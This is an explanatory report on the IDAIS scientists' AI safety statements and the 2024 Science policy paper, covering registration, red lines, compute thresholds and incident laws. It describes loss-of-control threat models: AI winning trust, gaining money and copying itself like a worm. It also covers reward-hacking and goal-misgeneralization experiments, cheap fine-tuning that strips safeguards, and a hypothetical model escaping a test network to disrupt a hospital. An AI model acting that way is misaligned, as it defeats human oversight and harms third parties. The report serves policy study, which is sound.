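# Detailed policy consensus statements by leading AI scientists, 2023 to 2025

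## The five texts, their dates and their signers

Between October 2023 and July 2025, groups of AI scientists from China and the West signed four joint statements on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and what governments and companies should do about them. Each statement came out of one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of closed meetings of scientists and governance experts, and is named after the place where they met: Oxford (October 2023), Beijing (March 2024), Venice (September 2024) and Shanghai (July 2025, also called the Shanghai Consensus). An overlapping group published a policy paper in *Science* in May 2024.

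Besides giving a warning, the signers of these five texts asked for a duty to register powerful models with governments, limits that no AI system may cross, proof from developers that their systems are safe, and a fixed share of research money. These requests are not binding, since the signers did not officially represent their governments.

Earlier in 2023, researchers had mostly said only that the danger was real. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern neural networks, signed it, as did the heads of leading AI companies. The statement proposed no specific measures, which is probably part of why so many people could sign it. Scimex's *How do we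 manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?* carries a release in which the publisher of *Science* said that researchers had warned of extreme risks but lacked a consensus about how to manage them.

The scientists met near Oxford from 18 to 20 October 2023 and published their statement on 31 October, the day before the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The timing was deliberate, because one stated purpose of the meeting was to inform talks between governments, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Later texts were timed similarly. The *Science* paper came out the day before the second summit, in Seoul, and the Shanghai meeting ended the day before China's World AI Conference opened in the same city.

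### Frontier models, training compute and loss of control

Most of the demands concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A model at the frontier in 2023 may be ordinary two years later. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues focused on a small number of systems trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, and they wanted regulators to spare small and predictable models undue bureaucracy. To follow that advice, regulators need a way to tell which models are at the frontier.

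One candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that a developer spends on training a model. A common rule of thumb for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer can work this figure out before training begins, whereas a dangerous capability shows only once somebody has a model to test. But compute is a rough stand-in for capability. As training methods improve, developers get the same ability out of fewer operations, so a fixed threshold lets more capable models through as the years pass.

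Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. An autonomous system with undesirable goals might actively evade people by winning their trust, acquiring money, influencing decision-makers and copying itself across servers as a computer worm does. Or people might hand over control themselves. If AI systems work faster and more cheaply than employees, then companies, governments and armies that insist on checking every decision will lose ground to competitors that don't, and will eventually stop checking too.

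The signers distinguish loss of control from misuse, in which a person uses a system to do harm, such as helping to design a biological weapon. A measure against misuse may do little against loss of control. For example, screening customers might keep a terrorist from using a model, but it has no effect on a model that pursues its own goal.

### The founders and the Safe AI Forum

Four computer scientists convened the Oxford meeting and are considered the founders of IDAIS. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, founded the research institute Mila and has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Andrew Yao, the first Chinese scientist to win that prize, is a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Ya-Qin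 Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Hinton, who has won the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, did not sign in Oxford but signed the next three statements.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, organised the Oxford meeting with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation, according to its *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had worked with FAR.AI on that meeting, then founded the Safe AI Forum, which has run the dialogues since. The forum began as a project under FAR.AI's sponsorship. FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* dates the separation to the second half of 2024, while its *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced the completed move to an independent non-profit on 1 May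 2025. The forum says it takes no money from corporate AI labs. One of its funders is the Packard Foundation in California, whose *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants for the dialogues of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

### The texts side by side

Five terms in the last column of the table need defining. Registration is a duty to tell a government about a model or training run above a set threshold. A red line is a capability that no AI system may have, or an action that none may take, whatever the benefit. A safety case is a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A tripwire is an observable event that triggers a response agreed in advance. Verification refers to methods for checking another party's claims about its AI systems without relying on trust.

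| Text | Date and place | Hosts and convenors | Length or form | Signers | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford statement | 18–20 October 2023, Ditchley Park; publication on 31 October | CHAI, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation; convenors Bengio, Yao, Russell, Ya-Qin Zhang | About 480 words | 19 | Registration; independent audits; red lines with immediate shutdown; one third of AI research spending for safety |
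| Beijing statement | 10–11 March 2024, Aman Summer Palace | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI; no separate convenors named | About 640 words | 24 | Five specific red lines; registration; access to global markets only for countries that meet common standards; one third for safety |
| *Science* paper | Preprint October 2023; publication on 20 May 2024 | No meeting; Bengio is first author | Four journal pages | 25 authors | Well-funded oversight bodies; mandatory risk assessments; safety cases; rules that tighten at set capability milestones; one third for safety |
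| Venice statement | 6–8 September 2024 (5–8 in one account), Casa dei Tre Oci | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute; convenors Bengio, Yao, Russell, Ya-Qin Zhang | About 1,400 words | 31 | Agreements on emergency preparedness, with registration and tripwires; safety cases; global funds for safety and verification research |
| Shanghai statement | 22–25 July 2025, Shanghai | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory; no separate convenors named | Case studies of AI deception and three recommendations | 32 | Safety evaluations and monitoring by developers; red lines that outsiders can verify; research on systems that are safe by design |

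The Oxford statement already contains most of the later demands, in a line or two each, and in Beijing the signers worked out one of them in detail. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines, covering autonomous copying or self-improvement, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception. The signers promised to extend the list at later meetings, and presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads the next day. According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' own account of this closed meeting, the officials "expressed enthusiasm", which commits them to very little.

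The Venice participants took up the question of who would enforce a list of prohibitions. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) is more than twice as long as the Beijing statement, and most of the added text covers institutions, audits and methods of checking. "Global public good" is an economics term for something that benefits every country, including those that did not pay for it. The signers used it to argue that states should cooperate on safety research even while they compete over AI capabilities.

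Earlier statements had placed the gravest dangers mostly in the future, but in Shanghai the signers wrote that "some AI systems today already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their makers' safety efforts. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) takes the new wording as a sign of greater urgency, and otherwise finds much of the content familiar from the earlier meetings. This is an insider's interpretation, since Concordia AI is an AI safety organisation whose head signed the statement.

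### The *Science* paper

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues, is a peer-reviewed policy forum in *Science*. Policy forums are short pieces in which authors discuss what scientific findings mean for public policy. The journal accepts opinion in them but asks authors to acknowledge other views. Reviewers of such a paper judge its argument. The paper reports no experiment that another laboratory could repeat, so its weight depends on its reasoning and on who signed it.

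Bengio and colleagues had posted a preprint in October 2023, the month of the Oxford meeting. Six of its 24 authors also signed the Oxford statement, and the call for one third of research budgets appears in both. By publication, the paper had 25 authors and its demands were more exact. In the preprint, they asked companies for "if-then" commitments, in which a developer states in advance what it will do if it finds a given dangerous capability in a model, and asked governments to be ready to license or pause the development of exceptionally capable systems. They did not yet mention safety cases. University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), the release for the final version, lists safety cases among the main recommendations, along with rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows.

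According to the same release, "such a large and international group of experts" had never before agreed on priorities for policy makers. Ten weeks earlier, 24 people from China, the West and Singapore had signed the Beijing statement, which also lists priorities for governments. The later group was larger by one person, so the claim is true.

### Where the sources disagree

Accounts differ on the date of the scientists' first meeting, at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* gives 31 October, the day the statement came out. Tsinghua University gives 18 to 20 October and adds that more than 20 experts attended, of whom only some signed. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives the same dates as Tsinghua and cites the text as the "Ditchley Statement".

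IDAIS dates the Venice event to 5 to 8 September, while FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) dates it to 6 to 8 September. Both describe a three-day event, which fits the later start. Participants may have arrived on the 5th.

Some of the signer counts are uncertain. Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025) reported that Hinton and 20 others signed in Shanghai, but IDAIS lists 32 names, including staff of the Safe AI Forum. Its list for Venice has 31 names and omits Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the convenors, although IDAIS has elsewhere counted him as a signer. Bengio, Yao, Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield are on the published lists for all five texts. If Zhang signed the Venice text, he is the fifth person to have signed them all.

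After Shanghai, the Safe AI Forum and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative hosted a fifth dialogue at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, according to Tsinghua University's Chinese-language notice on the meeting (2026). Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that all four founders attended and that the participants signed a declaration on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse.

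## The argument for binding rules before the science is settled

The IDAIS statements give only a few sentences of reasons for their demands. Of the five texts, only the *Science* paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, argues the case at length. Its authors want governments to write binding rules now for AI systems that do not exist yet, although researchers disagree about when such systems will arrive. The argument runs as follows:

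1. AI is advancing fast, and AI systems may outperform people in many critical fields within this decade or the next.
2. Companies are building systems that pursue goals on their own.
3. Nobody has a reliable method for making such systems safe.
4. Safety research and government oversight lag behind.
5. Governments should therefore prepare rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches set levels of capability.

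If progress were slow, governments could wait for better evidence. If a reliable safety method existed, they could simply require companies to use it.

Most of the 25 authors are computer scientists. The others include the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the policy scholar Xue Lan, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate in economics who died two months before publication. They call their text a consensus paper, but it records agreement only among people who chose to sign it. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign and rejects much of the argument. The authors' declared interests could influence them in different directions. Shai Shalev-Shwartz is chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, while David Krueger joined the board of the non-profit Center for AI Policy in 2024.

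### How fast AI is advancing

The authors of the *Science* paper support their claim about speed with three growth rates. Spending on training the most advanced models was tripling every year, computing chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. If all three trends continue, the effective compute behind the largest models (raw computation adjusted for better algorithms) grows about tenfold a year:

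3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5

Tenfold compute does not make a model ten times as capable, since each further increase brings a smaller gain. The figure for algorithms is also uncertain, because it comes from Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), which concerns image recognition, and language models may progress at a different rate.

In the preprint, Bengio and colleagues argued that companies had enough cash for training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger than the latest ones. They pointed to Alphabet, Google's parent company, which held $113.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2022. Training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had cost an estimated $50 million, or more than $100 million for the whole process according to OpenAI's chief executive. Alphabet's reserves were therefore about 1,100 to 2,300 times the cost of GPT-4. If spending triples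 every year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, it reaches 100 times that cost in 2027 and 1,000 times in 2029. After that, spending could keep tripling only if AI products or outside investors brought in the money.

The authors also see no fundamental reason for progress to stop at human level, since AI already beats people at strategy games and at predicting protein shapes. This is weaker support than the growth rates, because games and proteins have clear right answers that a system can learn from, and much human work does not.

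LeCun thinks that language models will not reach human-level intelligence however large they get, because they learn mainly from text and lack a working model of the physical world. If he is right, the arithmetic above is little help in predicting when such intelligence will arrive. But he does expect machines to reach that level another way, so he disagrees with the authors more about method and timing than about whether it will happen. The authors concede that they do not know how AI will develop. They ask governments to take the possibility of fast progress seriously, but do not predict it.

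Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object that society would have time to notice problems and adapt even if the models improved quickly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and companies to be similarly slow with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

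However, some of the dangers in the *Science* paper do not depend on wide adoption. A hacker needs access to only one capable model, and a system that can copy itself to other servers could do so while its developer is still testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders get the same tools and can find their own security holes first. This probably holds better for software, which a company can patch in days, than for a new virus, because protecting people against it takes longer.

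The forecast of "this decade or the next" runs to the end of 2039, so nothing that happens by 2026 can refute it. Events can still show whether the danger seems nearer. In the London declaration of April 2026, Bengio, Yao, Russell and others warned that non-state actors with minimal technical capacity would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science* in 2024, had said only that AI was making progress in hacking and might soon pose unprecedented problems of control. The later warning is much more specific, but it is another forecast by some of the same people, not a measurement. Few critics now deny that the models have improved quickly. They disagree about whether this will lead to systems that outperform people across most work, and how soon the effects will reach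 beyond the laboratory.

### Systems that act on their own

GPT-4 was built to answer prompts, but Bengio and colleagues noted that developers had quickly adapted it to browse the web, design and carry out chemistry experiments, and operate other software, including other AI models. Companies now sell such systems as agents, so this part of the argument has become hard to dispute.

People could still decide how much freedom to give AI systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep control of them because unreliable systems are bad for business. The *Science* paper predicts the opposite, since a company that checks every decision falls behind one that doesn't. Both pressures exist, and which is stronger likely depends on who pays for mistakes. A bank that loses its own money has good reason to check its AI system's decisions, but a company whose system harms strangers has much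 less reason unless the law makes it pay.

### No reliable way to make them safe

The *Science* paper gives two reasons why a well-meaning developer might end up with a system that pursues the wrong goal. One is that developers train many systems with a reward signal, a number that rises when the system does well, and this number usually captures only part of what they want. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt demonstrated the problem in *The effects of reward misspecification* (2022), which the paper cites. In a traffic simulation, they rewarded an AI system for the average speed of cars, although they wanted short journeys. A larger model learned to hold cars back on the on-ramp, which kept motorway traffic fast while the waiting cars did not move.

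The other reason is that training never covers every situation. In *Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Langosco, Krueger and colleagues trained a system to play a video game in which it had to reach a coin at the far end of each level. When they moved the coin, the system ran past it to the end of the level. It had learned to go to the end rather than to the coin, and nobody could have detected this during training because the coin was always at the end.

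These experiments are small, and today's language models follow instructions far better than their predecessors. But the authors argue that some of these problems are unlikely to disappear as systems improve, because a more capable system is also better at exploiting gaps in its supervision. High ability also does not guarantee reliability. In *Adversarial policies beat superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues, including Russell, trained an opponent that regularly beat one of the strongest Go programs in the world, even though human amateurs could beat that opponent.

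The experiments show that training can produce unintended goals. The argument for catastrophic risk also depends on the claim that a powerful system with such a goal would resist correction, which the experiments do not show. Evidence of deceptive behaviour in newer models is relevant, but researchers still disagree about how strongly it supports that claim.

### Safety research and oversight lag behind

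The authors estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety. The estimate counts papers, so it misses companies' unpublished work, and it depends on what counts as safety research. For example, researchers first developed training on human feedback partly as a safety technique, and it then became a standard way to make chatbots more useful. Still, even if the true share were several times higher, safety would be a small part of the field. The authors want it to be far larger, so they call for a third of research budgets to go to safety.

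In the University of Oxford's release, Russell complains that "there are more regulations on sandwich shops than there are on AI companies." The release also compares the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the $6.7 billion budget of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA oversees most of America's food and all of its medicines, so the comparison doesn't show what an AI regulator should cost. But with $10 million a year, it is doubtful that the institute could independently test the products of companies that spend ten times that amount on a single training run.

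### Rules that tighten automatically

The central proposal, made in the *Science* paper, is for policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones". Strict requirements take effect if AI advances rapidly and relax if progress slows. The authors chose this design because it should be politically feasible among people who disagree about how soon powerful AI will come. Someone who expects slow progress can accept a strict rule because they expect it to apply rarely.

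Xue, a coauthor, had already written about regulation that adapts to an industry. The paper cites Xue's 2019 work on "agile governance" of emerging industries.

Suppose a law requires a developer to stop deployment once its model can copy itself to other servers without help in a standard test. Deployment can resume when the developer's security can withstand a hostile state's hackers. The rule costs little more than the testing if no model ever shows this ability. If one does in two years, the restriction applies that day, without a new law.

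Harder cases arise when the test result is wrong. A model might lack an ability in the laboratory but gain it after release, when users connect it to better tools, and the rule would then apply too late. Davidson and colleagues found in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), which the paper cites, that such additions can improve performance as much as a large increase in training compute. Because they know that tests miss things, the paper's authors also want developers to prove safety themselves and outside auditors to have access from the start of development.

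The part of the rule about relaxing requirements is less clear. A model that can copy itself does not lose that ability when progress slows, so a slowdown alone is no reason to loosen its restrictions. Relaxing makes sense for duties that concern the next generation of models, such as preparing security for a system that no longer seems imminent. It could also make sense once defences have caught up. The paper does not specify which of these the authors meant.

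Until governments pass such rules, the authors want companies to make the if-then commitments they had already requested in the preprint. In an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Karnofsky (2024) includes in such commitments a promise to delay deployment where necessary. These commitments work like the automatic rule, except that the company writes the condition, runs the test and decides whether to comply. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks since the Seoul summit, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), and new legislation increasingly includes these documents in its reporting requirements. A law that requires a company to report on its own framework is still weaker than one that sets the condition itself.

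The authors also want governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, such as ones that could circumvent human control, to limit the roles these systems may take in society, and to halt their development altogether. Frank Hutter, a co-author, said in Oxford's release that the world needs more AI research, not less, and that research on less capable open-source systems should stay easy to enter.

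### Acting on thin evidence

Critics object that a rule written before anyone has seen the danger will probably address the wrong problem. LeCun has compared demands for such rules to calling in 1925 for the regulation of jet airliners that cross oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Nobody then knew what a jet airliner would look like, so a safety rule for it would have been guesswork.

The authors cite pharmaceuticals, finance and nuclear energy as fields where government oversight reduces risk, but governments often tightened the rules in these fields after a disaster. In 1938, the US Congress required drug makers to show that new medicines were safe, a year after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people. This gives critics some help, because the example supports regulation but not regulation before harm occurs.

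Some of the evidence on present danger was also thin. Mouton, Lucas and Guest's *The operational risks of AI in large-scale biological attacks* (2024), which the authors also cite, compared teams that planned a biological attack using only the internet with teams that also had a language model. It found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The study tested models from 2023, so its result doesn't show whether later models would make a difference.

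The authors reply that waiting for proof is a poor policy when the harm could be irreversible. Unlike a plane crash, a permanent loss of control would leave nobody able to learn from it. In the preprint, Bengio and colleagues wrote that climate change took decades to acknowledge and confront, and that for AI, "decades could be too long".

A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, helps to locate the disagreement. Let p be the probability that a dangerous capability appears, L the loss if it appears and no rule is in place, C the cost of applying a strict rule, and c the cost of preparing one. The test misses a dangerous capability with probability m, and raises a false alarm with probability f when there is none. If the rule fully prevents the loss whenever the test works, preparing is better than waiting when

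c + (1 − p) × f × C < p × (1 − m) × (L − C)

The left side is the money wasted on preparation and false alarms, and the right side is the loss that the rule avoids. With invented values of c = 1, C = 10, L = 1,000, f = 0.2 and m = 0.3, the left side is 2.8 and the right side 69.3 if p is 10 per cent, so preparing is clearly better. If p is 0.1 per cent, the two sides are 3.0 and 0.7, so waiting is better.

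The automatic trigger makes the dispute about probability less important but doesn't end it. Better tests matter to both camps because they lower m and f. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the calculation because they regard estimates of p for AI catastrophes as too unreliable to guide policy. They also think C could be very high, since licensing might concentrate powerful AI in a few companies and leave society more fragile if one of them fails. They prefer measures that help under many futures, such as stronger defences and better monitoring. The authors want monitoring too, so the two sides disagree mainly about licences and the power to halt development.

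### Present harms

Another objection is that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI already harms, such as through biased decisions about jobs or welfare. In both versions of the paper, the authors reply that misinformation and algorithmic discrimination are already evident, and that dealing with these harms and preparing for later dangers "is not a question of either/or", because present harms and later dangers often share mechanisms and solutions.

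This is plainly true of some of the proposals. Incident reporting, whistleblower protection and legal liability would help someone whom an algorithm wrongly refused a benefit, as well as guard against catastrophe. The preprint by Bengio and colleagues also lists reducing bias among its research problems. Security against state-level hackers and licences for systems that could evade human control would do little for that person, and a regulator with $10 million a year has to choose among such measures. The objection is therefore stronger as a criticism of how an underfunded agency might set its priorities than as a criticism of the argument for rules. The authors' best answer to it is their demand for much larger budgets.

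### From preprint to publication

Bengio and colleagues released the preprint on 24 October 2023, according to CHAI, co-author Russell's research centre. In the seven months before publication, they made their argument more cautious in some places and more demanding in others.

In the preprint, Bengio and colleagues wrote that "no one currently knows how to reliably align AI behavior with complex values". The 2024 version omits this sentence and instead explains how reward signals and limited training data lead to unintended goals. That explanation is easier to test than a claim about what no one knows.

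The authors also softened their claims about governments. In 2023 they wrote that AI had no governance frameworks comparable to those for medicines or nuclear energy. In 2024 they wrote that the existing frameworks were far less developed and slow to keep up. By then the United States had issued an executive order on AI, the European Union had agreed on its AI Act, and the governments at Bletchley Park had signed a declaration. The authors cite all three and find that they barely address autonomous systems.

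The demands grew stricter between the preprint and the published version. The preprint recommends that regulators have access to advanced systems before deployment, and the published version recommends that outside auditors have access to the systems' inner workings from the start of development. The published version also adds automatic triggers, which changed the argument because the 2023 proposal tied standards to capabilities but had no mechanism for loosening them if fast progress did not come.

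### The same case in the IDAIS preambles

The IDAIS statements make this argument briefly in their opening sentences. In Oxford, the signers wrote that coordinated action was critical to keep "uncontrolled frontier AI development" from posing unacceptable risks to humanity. In the Beijing preamble, published two months before the *Science* paper, the signers warned of catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes" and expected them to grow as AI approaches human intelligence. They then cited the Cold War, when scientists and governments worked together to avert a nuclear catastrophe. The comparison supports cooperation between rivals more than it supports the forecast, because in the Cold War the weapons already existed and both sides had seen what they did.

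Like the *Science* paper, the Venice preamble begins with rapid progress. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, the magazine of the institute that hosted the meeting, quotes its opening on a world in which AI "meets and surpasses human intelligence". According to Futurism, the signers added that experts agree such systems are likely "in the coming decades", and that many believe they will arrive imminently. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because a forecast of "decades" is loose enough for LeCun to accept, and he draws the opposite conclusion about regulation.

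The signers in Shanghai relied less on forecasts and more on the behaviour of existing systems. If that evidence holds, it partly answers the objection that the rules address no observed danger. It does not show how soon the same behaviour would appear in a system capable of great damage.

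## Registration, incident reporting and emergency plans

The automatic rules in the *Science* paper work only if governments know which models exist and hear quickly when one causes trouble. In differing words, the *Science* paper and the statements signed in Oxford and Venice called for both registration and incident reporting, while the statement signed in Beijing called only for registration.

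### Four versions of the demand

The Oxford version (IDAIS, 2023) has the widest reach. Anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a certain level of capability would have to register it, including open-source copies and derivatives. The signers wanted registration to give governments the view of emerging risks that they lacked at the time. Taken literally, "use" covers every clinic that rents a chatbot to answer patients. The signers probably had larger users in mind, but they set no minimum size.

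They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. Developers would have to share their risk assessments, risk management policies and predictions of how a system will behave in outside tests and after release. Asking for predictions is unusual. If a developer expects its model to solve 5 per cent of a set of hacking tasks and it solves 40 per cent, the regulator learns that the developer doesn't understand its own system.

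In Beijing, the signers extended registration to training runs and allowed governments to set the threshold by compute as well as by capability. They wanted countries to introduce this registration immediately. The published IDAIS text also gives registration a second purpose, to provide "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". This brings it closer to licensing, which requires a developer to wait for an answer rather than just notify the government and carry on. The signers didn't specify whether a government may refuse a registration.

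In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio and colleagues ask for registration of key information about frontier systems and their data sets "throughout their life cycle", so a developer would have to update its entry when a model changes. They also want incident reporting, whistleblower protection and monitoring of supercomputer use, and they criticise rules that only require companies to report the results of voluntary or vague tests shortly before release. One reason for such duties is that companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. Whistleblower protection is meant for cases where a company learns of a risk and doesn't disclose it.

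The IDAIS Venice statement made registration part of emergency preparedness. It proposed that national AI safety authorities agree to introduce model registration and disclosures, incident reporting, tripwires and contingency plans. Each authority would first need the power to detect and respond to incidents in its own country. The authorities would then write a global contingency plan together, and an international body would ensure that every state adopted a minimum set of measures. The signers wanted states to prepare in this way regardless of when advanced AI arrives. The statement did not repeat the thresholds from the Beijing statement or describe what a tripwire should look like.

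### How a compute threshold works

A compute threshold lets a government require notice before the model exists. In the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D, the 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to adjust the parameters afterwards. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

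This is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's of 10²⁶. A model with the same number of parameters would cross the European threshold after training on about 4 trillion tokens and the Californian threshold after about 42 trillion.

Such a run would take 16,000 chips about 65 days if each chip carried out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which makes it hard to hide. A government that monitors large data centres, as the Oxford signers proposed, could notice an unregistered run of this size.

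For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N counts only the parameters used. A model with a trillion parameters might use 40 billion per token, so N would be 40 billion. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the total in the first example, even though this model has more parameters.

**Fine-tuned copies.** Suppose somebody downloads the 400-billion-parameter model and trains it on another billion tokens to remove its safeguards. This takes 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or one 15,000th of the original training compute, and eight chips can do it in nine days. The copy falls far below any threshold if the law counts only new training, but if the law adds the original compute, every hobbyist's copy is above the threshold too. The Oxford signers chose to include derivatives, which covers the dangerous copy but also thousands of harmless ones. European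 Commission guidelines from July 2025 generally treat whoever modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. That is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in this example, so the person who removes the safeguards has nothing to report.

**Distilled models.** In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of such answers takes about 10²³ FLOP. The EU AI Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which adds 1.6 × 10²⁴ here. The total is still below the 10²⁵ threshold, even if the small model comes close to the large one at one dangerous skill. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 instead counted a distilled model as a frontier model if its own training cost more than $5 million, which is far more than the small model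 in this example would cost.

Many models now reason at length before they answer. A model that generates a million tokens instead of a thousand uses a thousand times as much computation, and it may solve problems that it failed before. The figure in the register stays at 3.6 × 10²⁵ because it counts only the computation used in training. The developer would have to test the model with the longest reasoning that customers can buy, and test it again when that limit rises.

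A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. At the rate of algorithmic progress given in the *Science* paper, a result that once took 10²⁶ FLOP takes only 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP three years later.

These cases favour the Beijing wording, in which either compute or capability can trigger the duty. A compute threshold gives governments early notice of the largest training runs. A capability threshold can cover the modified copy and the small student model, but only if somebody tests them, and the person who removed the safeguards from the copy is unlikely to submit it for testing.

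### The law in late 2026

Only a few jurisdictions are starting to make some risk management practices legal requirements, according to an expert report summarised by IISD, a Canadian think tank. The table compares the main rules on notification and reporting.

| Rule | Who must report | Information in advance | Deadline after a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump repealed in January 2025 | Companies that train or plan to train models with more than 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for models that learn mainly from biological sequences) | Training activities, security of the weights (the model's learned parameters), test results | None |
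| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice |
| China's measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023 | Providers of public services that could influence opinion | Security assessment and filing with the internet regulator | 1 to 4 hours for most operators under separate rules on cybersecurity incidents |
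| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Public report at release; the largest companies also send the state summaries of risks from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Safety framework; filing with a state office | 72 hours |

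The European rule is closest to what the Beijing signers asked for. The two-week notification period begins when the model meets the threshold or when the provider knows that it will, which can be before training ends. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold because of its capabilities, and a provider can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk. However, most of the duties apply to models on the European market, so a company that uses a model only for internal research may have nothing to notify.

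China has the longest-running filing system, but its assessment focuses on training data and on whether a service's answers break Chinese content rules. Even a small chatbot needs a filing if it is offered to the public, while a far more capable model kept inside a laboratory does not. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed their filings.

President Biden signed the American order the day before the Oxford statement came out. Of the rules in the table, the order came closest to registering training runs themselves, because it covered companies that were only planning one. It also required owners of large computing clusters to report them. No federal law has replaced the order. California and New York rely more on public documents and incident reports, so their officials may not learn about a model until its developer announces it.

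### An incident from detection to foreign notice

A usable tripwire needs an event, an agreed response, a deadline and a condition for returning to normal. A company that tests a model's hacking skills on a closed network might set this one: if any copy of the model contacts an outside address or alters a log, software suspends all copies at once, the company informs the national authority within an hour, and testing resumes only when the authority agrees. A contingency plan for what happens next lists the people on duty, the evidence to keep, the order in which to send notices and who may speak to a foreign government.

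In a hypothetical case, a Californian company is testing an unreleased model, and the United States and China have both adopted the kind of plan the Venice signers wanted.

| Time after the escape | Event | Response under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Monitoring software detects a connection to the internet | The software suspends all copies, and engineers secure the logs |
| 1 hour | Engineers find that one copy had already planted a program in the booking system of a hospital in Guangzhou, which has stopped working | The company gives the US authority the model's registration number, the addresses involved and a list of what it does not yet know |
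| 90 minutes | Officials look up the model's abilities and find that a partner company also runs it | They order the partner to pause and warn operators of similar systems |
| 2½ hours | Officials confirm serious harm abroad | They notify Beijing that a company caused an accident, list the addresses to block and name an engineer to call |
| 24 hours | The hospital is working from backups | Both sides exchange updates and confirm that the program is gone |
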